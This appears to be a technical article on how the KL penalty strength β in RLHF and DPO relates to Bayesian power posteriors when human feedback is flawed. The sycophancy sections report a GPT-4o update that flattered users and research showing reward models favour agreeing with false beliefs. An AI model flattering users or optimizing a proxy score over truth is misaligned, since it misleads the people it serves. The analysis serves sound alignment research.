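# Choosing the strength of regularization toward a reference model when feedback is misspecified

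## What does the penalty toward a reference model do, and how can feedback be misspecified?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The trained model writes fluently, but it also reproduces the insults and falsehoods in its training data. Developers therefore tune it further, using judgments of its responses from people or other models. These judgments are imperfect, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of that penalty. Choosing β when the feedback is flawed resembles deciding how far to trust data when the model of the data is wrong, a problem statisticians have worked on for years.

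### The steps of feedback tuning

The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in three phases. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses. This gives the reference model, π_ref. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask raters which of the two is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. In the last phase they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The objective in that phase is to find the model π that maximizes

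E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and r(x, y) is the score from the reward model. E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from π, the model in training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

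Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the probabilities hadn't changed, and about 0.69 if one response had received all the probability. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.51. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, any positive probability in the tuned model makes the divergence infinite, so tuning under this penalty can only reweight responses the reference model could already produce.

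Suppose the favored response scores 1 and the other scores 0. Increasing the favored response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.04, much less than the gain. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the optimum lies much nearer the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the tuned model's output similar to the text the reward model was fitted to, since the reward model is accurate only on such text, and it preserves variety. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. Part of the case for a positive β is therefore unrelated to bad feedback, which makes it hard to read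 β purely as a measure of distrust in the feedback.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, the first RLHF work on language models chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β to maintain it. Later recipes mostly fix β at a small value, such as 0.05 in one current codebase. Many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents now drop the penalty. Their rewards often come from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization, in which the score rises while quality falls. The choice of β matters most when the score comes from someone's judgment.

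### From comparisons to scores

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If A and B have equal scores, the rule predicts that raters will choose each half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favor means they choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences count, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the rule implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real raters may not follow this pattern.

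Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and from it they express a response's reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons:

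L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. To match raters who choose y_w 73% of the time, the two log-ratios must differ by 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and only 2 at β = 0.5. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to the reference here too. (Some papers describe it the other way round. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, associate a larger β with stronger updates, since β also scales each gradient step.)

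### Counting the same evidence more or less than once

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the updated distribution. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) defines a power posterior the same way, except that the likelihood is first raised to a power. That power is the learning rate, η (τ in the paper). It is unrelated to an optimizer's step size, which machine-learning researchers also call the learning rate.

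Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, θ, with a uniform prior. Ten tosses give eight heads, so the likelihood is θ⁸(1 − θ)². Raising it to the power η multiplies both exponents by η, as if there had been fewer or more tosses.

| η | Tosses count as | Mean of θ | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.71 | 89% |
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.75 | 97% |
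| 2 | 16 heads, 4 tails | 0.77 | 99.6% |

The most probable value of θ is 0.8 in every row because, with a flat prior, the power changes only how concentrated the posterior is around that value.

Korbak interprets feedback tuning in the same terms, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and β controlling how strongly the evidence counts. Under this interpretation, β should be larger when we trust the feedback less, though whether that is right depends on what is wrong with the feedback.

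### Three faults of feedback

The simplest fault is too few comparisons. Suppose 60% of all raters would prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. If three raters see the pair, all three will choose A about one time in five, and the best-fitting score difference is then infinite. This is sampling error, and more comparisons correct it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that how quickly they do so depends on the margin between the responses in each pair and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, the data cannot determine the score gap between the groups.

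More data do not help when no set of scores could produce the raters' choices. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. According to Pukdee and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A would then multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The best available fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, no matter how many such votes are collected.

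This is model misspecification, meaning that no setting of the statistical model reproduces the distribution behind the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, fitting still returns the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the true one in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. (Statisticians call the parameter of this closest distribution pseudo-true.) Collecting a different mix of pairs can therefore change the learned reward, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

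*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that cycles also arise within one person, when different attributes decide different comparisons. Pooling raters is the more common cause, since almost every dataset combines many of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, if all pairs are equally likely to appear, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This is a voting rule called Borda count, which ignores how strongly raters feel. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something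 else, so tuning removes information that the poorer students badly need.

However, the Pell Grant case is hard to classify as misspecification. If 80% of users prefer the other content, a score difference of 1.39 describes the pooled choices exactly. With only two kinds of content to compare, the statistical model is correct, but the poorer students still lose out.

In target mismatch, the model describes the feedback well, but the feedback measures something other than what developers want. Flattery is the standard example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts and encouraged their impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behavior to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up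 and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. A small trial before release had raised no concerns because the users in it liked the model. Asking more users would presumably have produced more approval.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the learned reward favors agreement with a user's false belief whenever raters prefer agreement to correction on average, measured in log-odds. This holds even when the model of how raters choose is exactly right and the data are unlimited. They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

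How much of this comes from human raters is less certain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the responses in three large preference datasets and found only a weak general preference for agreement. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. This kind of target mismatch seems limited to certain questions and certain ways of collecting votes, so a single penalty strength, which weakens all the feedback equally, is an imprecise way to correct it.

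### Why the remedies differ

The coin example shows the difference. Suppose a clerk entered every toss twice, so that the ten entries represent only five tosses. The usual model wrongly treats all ten as independent, so ordinary Bayes is overconfident. Setting η = 0.5 gives exactly the right posterior. Now suppose the coin is fair, but the clerk records six in ten tails as heads. Over time, 80% of the entries will be heads, and the model fits them perfectly with θ = 0.8. Lowering η widens the posterior, but its peak stays at 0.8. Moving the peak to 0.5 requires information about the clerk's errors.

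The same contrast applies to comparisons, though less cleanly than to coins. Misspecification shows up in the data, for example when raters split on a pair differently than the model predicts, and developers can respond with a richer model. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, which exposes disagreement among raters. When no better model is available, giving the data less weight is a reasonable fallback. Target mismatch may not show up in the data, and a more flexible reward model will only copy the raters' bias more faithfully, so the remedy has to come from outside the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief, which requires a way to detect both the endorsement and the falsehood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing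 who rates and rebalancing the data before training.

Developers must set β before they know which of these faults their feedback has, or how badly. Statisticians face the same difficulty even in simple problems. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) consider a fair coin whose records are slightly corrupted, so that heads appear 51% of the time. With enough tosses, a standard Bayesian analysis gives near certainty that the coin is unfair. Their method limits how many tosses the data can count for. If the analyst expects corruption to shift the frequency by about 0.02, the limit is 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250, and 100,000 tosses count as about 1,235. A record with 51% heads is then consistent with a fair coin, while one with 56% heads is still evidence against it. But the analyst has to estimate the 0.02. A developer who sets β to 0.05 is implicitly making a similar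 estimate and applying it to every comparison, although, as He and colleagues observe, preference datasets mix plain factual errors with matters of taste and mislabeled pairs.

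## How is a KL penalty equivalent to a power on a likelihood?

Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution behind DPO in an appendix. For a single prompt, both parts of the objective are averages over responses sampled from π, so they combine into one:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Taking out a factor of −β, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β), puts everything inside a single logarithm:

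−β E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

The denominator, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), would be a probability distribution over responses if its values summed to 1. Dividing by the sum, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

In terms of π*, the objective is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Any other model falls short of this maximum by β times its divergence from π*, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*).

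In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, one scoring 1 and the other 0, setting β = 2 gives the favored response a weight of 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.82 and leaves the other at 0.5. Normalizing these weights gives the optimal probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38, and an objective of 0.56. Raising the favored response's probability to 0.9 lowers the objective to 0.16, and this shortfall of 0.40 is twice the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.62, 0.38). At β = 0.1, the favored response's optimal probability is more than 99.99%.

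This result is much older than language models. Physicists call π* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists arrived at the same form in the 2000s. Dymetman (2026) traces this history in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and remarks that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered the result. Dymetman also gives a short proof whose one technical condition is that Z must be finite, which is certain whenever rewards have an upper limit.

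### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, develop the Bayesian interpretation of tuning, with π* as the posterior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In their appendix, they treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y passes some test, which requires rewards of zero or below. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 Bayes' rule gives π* as the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

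Normalizing that posterior exactly would mean summing over every possible text. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF gets around this with a lower bound on the log-probability that a text from the reference model passes:

log P(pass) = log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) ≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective at β = 1, and the gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*). Adjusting a tractable distribution to raise such a bound brings the distribution closer to the posterior, and statisticians call this variational inference.

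The derivation sets β to 1, and Korbak and colleagues remark that any other value can be absorbed into r. That is true, but it hides the choice this whole subject is about. Keeping β visible gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [exp(r(y))]^(1/β),

which is a power posterior with learning rate η = 1/β. A β of 2 counts the evidence half, and a β of 0.5 counts it twice.

Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, and they pass the test with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. At β = 1, the tuned model gives the responses probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At β = 0.5, the test is counted twice, so the weights are squared to 0.81 and 0.09, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. These would be the correct posterior probabilities if the responses had passed two independent tests, each with the same pass rates. If there was only one test and the tuned model is meant to represent a belief, it is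 overconfident in the same way as the analysis of the clerk who entered every coin toss twice.

Korbak and colleagues claim that their view has the advantage of separating two kinds of failure. The target π* may not capture what developers want, or training may not reach the target. Training can fall short because the network may be unable to represent π* and because developers often stop early. β is part of the target's definition, so a model that stops well short of π* in effect reflects less of the evidence than 1/β implies.

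Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian perspective "currently offers limited guidance for design choices" such as hyperparameters, which include β. They also report that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model during RLHF training, a pattern they could not explain. The closed form partly explains this pattern. When η is small, the gain in average reward is about η times the variance of the reward under the reference model, and the divergence is about half of η² times that variance, so the gain grows as the square root of the divergence. But this calculation compares optimal policies at different values of β, while the observed pattern occurs within a single training run.

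The equivalence has been more useful for designing algorithms. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on proprietary models, which outsiders can query but not retrain. The method treats the fixed model as the prior and draws approximate samples from π* directly. It runs many attempts at a task in parallel, predicts how much reward each will earn, and periodically replaces unpromising attempts with copies of promising ones. It beat prompting in simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. Even here, the theory did not determine β, so Hwang and colleagues set it to 1 when training the reward predictor and adjusted the temperature afterward.

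### β has no meaning until the reward has a scale

The policy π* depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying both by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. A developer whose rewards run from 0 to 1 and who uses β = 0.05 gets the same model as one who rescales those rewards to run from 0 to 100 and uses β = 5. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore defines β as the penalty weight divided by the overall scale of the task reward.

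A published β means little without the reward's units. Shifting rewards to average zero, which Rafailov and colleagues mention from earlier work, doesn't help because it leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would change their scale, and therefore the meaning of any β chosen beforehand.

Sequence length can also change the scale. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a simplified case in which a sequence has m independent symbols and its reward is the average of their rewards. Applying a coefficient λ to the whole sequence is then the same as applying mλ to each symbol. With 200 symbols, a coefficient of 0.1 looks like weak regularization but is equivalent to a strong 20 on each symbol. Real text isn't a string of independent symbols, but the example shows that the choice between summing and averaging rewards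 can change the effective β by a factor of hundreds.

### A unit from raters' choices

The Bradley–Terry model gives scores a natural scale, because multiplying every score by c changes its predictions. When two scores differ by 1, the model predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

The exponentiated reward then has a meaning of its own. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater has an implicit distribution p* over responses and prefers A to B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule, and for pairs it is the Bradley–Terry model under another name. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fitted reward satisfies exp(r(y)) ∝ p*(y). The tuned model is therefore

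π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p*(y)^(1/β),

a form that Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, also derive. The power applies to the rater's preference distribution, while the reference model always enters exactly once.

Jiao and colleagues consider a reference model that already matches the rater's preferences, so that π_ref = p*. Tuning still changes the model, because the target becomes p* to the power 1 + 1/β. If both the model and the rater split 60/40 between two responses, tuning moves the model to 69/31 at β = 1 and to 99/1 at β = 0.1. The formula treats the reference model and the rater as independent evidence, even if their agreement came from training the reference model on examples that the same raters liked.

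p* also doesn't always describe an actual person. In a toy experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, but the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. A model fitted as though there were a single rater outputs lukewarm coffee, which neither rater wants. Similarly, when one simulated rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the tuned language model wrote many medium-length sentences. In such cases, the power applies to preferences that no actual rater holds.

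### What β = 1 means

A simple procedure produces the policy at β = 1. It comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), which studies image generators that let users keep one of several pictures, where the kept pictures end up in the training data of later models. In the paper's model of this process, the generator draws K samples, the user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and a new generator learns the distribution of the picks.

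When K is small, the user can't change the distribution much, because no response can become more than K times as likely as before. For example, a choice among four pictures can at most quadruple a picture's probability. As K grows, the distribution of picks approaches π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / E[exp(r)], where the average is over the reference model. This limit is π* at β = 1, so in these units β = 1 corresponds to one modeled rater choosing a single response from a very large number of the reference model's responses.

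Each further round samples from the generator that the previous round produced and multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) again. After k rounds the result is π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)), suitably normalized, so Ferbach and colleagues equate k rounds with RLHF at β = 1/k. A β of 0.1 corresponds to ten rounds, each applying the same rater's preferences in full. In the limit of infinitely many rounds, the generator produces only the responses with the highest reward. The same rule applies when developers tune a model, adopt the result as the new reference model, and tune again on the same reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m such rounds at β₀ equal a single round at β₀/m. For example, two rounds at 0.5 give the same policy as one round at 0.25.

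Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 is a bigger change than it looks. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* studies a sampler that draws n responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the optimal policy from the sampler's output is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At λ = 1, 28 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 550,000. This is an upper bound, and many cases need fewer samples, but it gives an idea of how rare the responses favored at a low β can be in the reference model's own output.

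A weakness of the Bradley–Terry unit is that it depends on how consistent the raters are. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) makes this explicit by adding a sharpness parameter τ, so that raters choose with weights exp(τr). If careful raters pick the better of two responses 88% of the time and hurried raters pick it 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 2 for the careful raters and 1 for the hurried ones, although the responses are the same. At equal β, the careful raters' feedback moves the model further. That seems reasonable if consistency reflects reliability, but raters can also be very consistent about something trivial, such as formatting, and hesitant about something important.

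### An example with a flawed reward

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses: a vague answer, a careful answer, and a polished answer that contains an invented fact. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The proxy rewards, in Bradley–Terry units, are 0, 2 and 3, so raters would choose the polished answer over the careful one 73% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 2 and −4.

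| β | Evidence counted | Vague | Careful | Polished | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | not at all | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2 | half | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 1 | once | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | twice | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 2.11 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | ten times | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | −3.99 |

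The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises and then falls sharply. At first, tuning mostly moves probability from the vague answer to the careful one, which is a real improvement. The polished answer starts out 39 times less likely than the careful one, and its extra point of proxy reward multiplies its relative odds by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, too small to matter much. The factor reaches 39 at β ≈ 0.27, and at lower β the polished answer is more likely than the careful one. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

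The best β in this example is about 0.88, which is close to 1 only by coincidence. If the polished answer were ten times rarer in the reference model, and the vague answer gained the lost probability, the best β would be about 0.5. If the polished answer deserved its score of 3, lowering β would always help. β = 1 has a clear meaning in Bradley–Terry units, but the formula doesn't make it the best choice.

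### Updating responses and updating rewards

So far the unknown quantity has been the response. The statistical literature on learning rates mostly deals with a different unknown, the parameters of a model, and feedback tuning has those too. Call the parameters of the reward model φ. Given n comparisons, a Bayesian would form a posterior over φ, and could raise the likelihood of the comparisons to a power:

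p(φ | comparisons) ∝ p(φ) × [Π σ(r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l))]^η, with the product taken over all n comparisons.

This η and 1/β are both powers, but they do different things. If 100 raters compare A with B and 88 choose A, the best-fitting score gap is log(88/12), or about 2, with a standard error of 0.31. Setting η = 0.5 makes the data count as 44 votes to 6. As with the coin, the best-fitting value stays the same and only the standard error changes, rising to 0.44. Raising β from 1 to 2 changes neither the gap nor its uncertainty, but it reduces the gap's effect on the model, so A's odds against B, relative to the reference model, go up by a factor of 2.7 instead of 7.3.

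With 10,000 comparisons split in the same proportions, the standard error is 0.03 at η = 1 and 0.04 at η = 0.5, so the power η hardly matters anymore. The choice between β = 1 and β = 2 still changes the odds by as much as before, because the formula for π* does not include the number of comparisons. Developers also usually keep only the best-fitting scores and discard the uncertainty about them, so a score gap based on three comparisons moves the model as much as an equal gap based on three thousand.

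The two updates are easy to confuse because the same algebra governs both. In the derivation of π*, replace responses with parameter settings, the reference model with the prior over parameters, and the reward with the log-likelihood of the data. Maximizing

E_q[log-likelihood] − T KL(q ‖ prior)

over distributions q then gives the prior times the likelihood to the power 1/T. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) presents this equivalence for Bayesian neural networks under the heading of "KL-divergence downweighting." Such a network therefore has its own KL coefficient, but the divergence is between distributions over weights, not over texts. Evidence that a certain T works well there, including the finding that neural networks often do better with powers above 1, can't be carried over to β without a further argument.

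*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) separates tempering, which raises only the likelihood to a power, from cooling, which raises the prior as well. This distinction applies directly to β, which tempers because the reference model keeps a power of 1 however small β gets. For neural networks with the usual bell-shaped priors, the difference is minor, since cooling is the same as tempering with a narrower prior. A language model's distribution over texts has no single width to adjust. Cooling would amplify the reference model's tendencies along with the feedback. In the three-response example, doubling both powers instead of only the power on the reward would cut the polished answer's probability from 0.16 to about 0.005, because the reference model rarely writes it.

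### DPO's β is not a power on the comparisons

The β in DPO's likelihood does not raise or lower the weight of each comparison, even though DPO seems to combine the two updates by fitting the language model directly to the comparisons.

DPO assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(βΔ), where Δ is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Raising the comparison's likelihood σ(Δ) to a power η would instead give σ(Δ)^η. With Δ = 2 and both β and η at 0.5, DPO gives the rater's choice σ(0.5 × 2) = 0.73 and the opposite choice 0.27, which sum to 1. The power gives σ(2)^0.5 = 0.94 and σ(−2)^0.5 = 0.35, which sum to 1.28, so they can't be the probabilities of the two choices.

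*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) draws the same distinction for image classifiers and finds that the two operations can have opposite effects. In the coin example, suppose the chance of heads θ has a uniform prior and a single toss comes up heads. Raising the likelihood θ to a large power pushes the posterior toward θ = 1, as if many tosses had all come up heads. Multiplying the log-odds of θ by a large number instead turns the likelihood into a step, nearly 0 for θ below 0.5 and nearly 1 above it. The posterior then spreads evenly over all θ above 0.5 and can't become any sharper, however large the multiplier.

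No other choice of η would make the two match. Raising the likelihood to a power multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by the same constant, which leaves the minimum where it was. Changing β moves the minimum because the required gap between log-ratios is proportional to 1/β.

DPO's β sets the power in the update over responses. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if raters follow the Luce rule, DPO's optimum is π_ref × p*^(1/β), normalized, which is the same as the RLHF solution. They checked this by tuning a small model on choices from a simulated rater at β = 1, 4 and 16, and the result matched the formula each time. The DPO loss has the Bradley–Terry model built in, so its β is already in Bradley–Terry units. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Trained to its optimum, DPO would count raters' preferences ten times at β = 0.1 and twice at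 β = 0.5.

This interpretation depends on how raters are assumed to judge responses. Dumoulin and colleagues also consider raters who judge only how much a response improves on what the reference model would normally write, with choice probabilities given by the DPO formula itself. In that case, DPO recovers the raters' ideal distribution exactly, and nothing is counted more than once. β then describes the raters instead of the developer's trust in them. At β = 0.1, they would have to be remarkably insensitive. If their ideal distribution raised A's odds against B by a factor of 22,000 over the reference model, they would still choose A only 73% of the time. That seems implausible, but comparisons alone can't rule it out, since the raters' choices would be the same under both accounts.

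## Is the tuned model a belief or a decision, and does that fix β?

A tuned language model's probabilities could represent a belief about responses or a rule for choosing them, and the formula for π* is the same in both cases. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is expressing a belief, while a goalkeeper who dives left on 70% of penalties is following a rule. The difference matters for β because evidence determines how far a belief should move from its prior, but a developer has to decide how far a rule should depart from a default.

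### Why coherent updates are exponential

Ordinary Bayes requires a probability model of the data. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) gives an update for analysts who have only a loss, a number for how badly a parameter value θ fits an observation x. To estimate a median, for instance, the analyst can use the loss |θ − x| without modeling the whole distribution. Statisticians call this approach generalized Bayes.

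The main requirement is coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then another must give the same posterior as updating on both at once with their losses added. Bissiri and colleagues add four milder conditions. A constant loss leaves the prior unchanged, and adding a constant to any loss makes no difference. Raising the loss of some values lowers their probability. Ruling out values before the update has the same effect as ruling them out afterward. Together, all five conditions imply that the posterior is the prior times the exponential of minus the loss, rescaled to sum to 1.

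Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, give a short proof using odds. Take three parameter values, A, B and C. The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. This must remain true after the update, so the update multiplies the odds between any two values by a factor g that depends only on the difference between their losses. Coherence then requires g(l + h) = g(l) × g(h), and the only decreasing functions with this property are g(l) = exp(−λl), with λ positive. Dividing the odds by 1 + l, for example, would be incoherent, because two successive losses of 1 would divide the odds by 4, while a single loss of 2 would divide them by 3.

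The proof doesn't determine λ, because a loss has no natural scale. Suppose three people wait 1, 2 and 9 minutes, and the candidates for the median wait are 2 and 5 minutes. The total absolute errors are 8 and 11, so with λ = 1 the data multiply the odds in favor of 2 minutes by e³, or about 20. If the analyst had recorded the same waits in seconds and kept λ = 1, the factor would be e¹⁸⁰, which has 79 digits before the decimal point.

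Bissiri and Walker's main example is a bookmaker who has set the odds for a horse race when it starts to rain. To update the odds with Bayes' rule, the bookmaker would need the probability of rain given that each horse wins, which is odd to estimate when it is already raining. The bookmaker can instead assign each horse a loss, with larger losses for horses that run badly in the wet. Similarly, developers tuning a model on feedback may have a reward for every response without a probability model behind it. Setting the loss to −r and λ to 1/β gives π*.

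The earlier result about repeated rounds of tuning is an instance of coherence, and it also holds when the rounds use different rewards. Tuning on one reward and then on a second, with the first tuned model as the new reference, gives the same optimum as tuning once on the sum of the two rewards at the same β. If the second round penalizes distance from the original reference model, the first reward has no effect on the final optimum. These results hold at every β, so coherence justifies the exponential form but gives no reason to choose one value of β over another.

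### When the result is a belief

Bissiri and colleagues describe their posterior as "a valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty," even when the loss is not a likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, disagree. They prove that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one if and only if the loss has the form

ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/η) log p_θ(x) + c(x),

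where p_θ is a genuine probability distribution over the data and c(x) doesn't depend on θ. They call the result a belief posterior in this case. In every other case they call it a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among the values of θ.

They also give a test, which is to sum exp(−ηℓ(θ; x)) over all possible data x for each θ. If the total is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it produces a real likelihood and leaves the posterior unchanged. If the total varies with θ, dividing by it would change the posterior.

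In their example, an analyst estimates the spread σ of observations y₁, ..., yₙ around zero, using the loss Σyᵢ²/(2σ²). This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian without the term n log σ, up to a constant. Without that term, the total in the test is proportional to σⁿ, so the update fails. With ten observations whose average square is 1, the loss is 5 at σ = 1 and 1.25 at σ = 2, so at η = 1 the update favors σ = 2 by a factor of about 42. The full Gaussian likelihood favors σ = 1 by a factor of 24. Whatever the data, the incomplete loss falls as σ grows, so it always favors a larger spread.

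McAlinn and Takanashi state the test slightly too strictly. Their theorem allows the term c(x), so an analyst may give each possible outcome a fixed weight before summing, and some losses that fail the test as stated would then pass. The Gaussian example fails under any weighting, because exp(−ηℓ) increases with σ at every nonzero y.

Under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons between responses, raising the probabilities of the two possible choices to the power 0.5 gives a total of 1.28 at a score gap of 2, as in the earlier comparison with DPO, but 1.41 at a gap of 0. The total is the same at every gap only when the power η is 1, even if the outcomes are weighted. A reward-model posterior that discounts independent comparisons is therefore not an ordinary belief under that model, though it can be one under another. When the clerk in the coin example enters every toss twice, the only possible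 pairs of entries are two heads and two tails, which have likelihoods θ² and (1 − θ)² if the entries are treated as independent. Raising these to the power 0.5 gives θ and 1 − θ, which always sum to 1, so the discount is part of a correct description of the data.

Passing the test does not always determine the scale. For the median, exp(−λ|θ − x|) integrates over x to 2/λ for every θ, so the update passes at every λ. Each λ corresponds to a different assumption about how widely the observations scatter, so the analyst needs to know something about the scatter to choose one.

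### When the result is a decision

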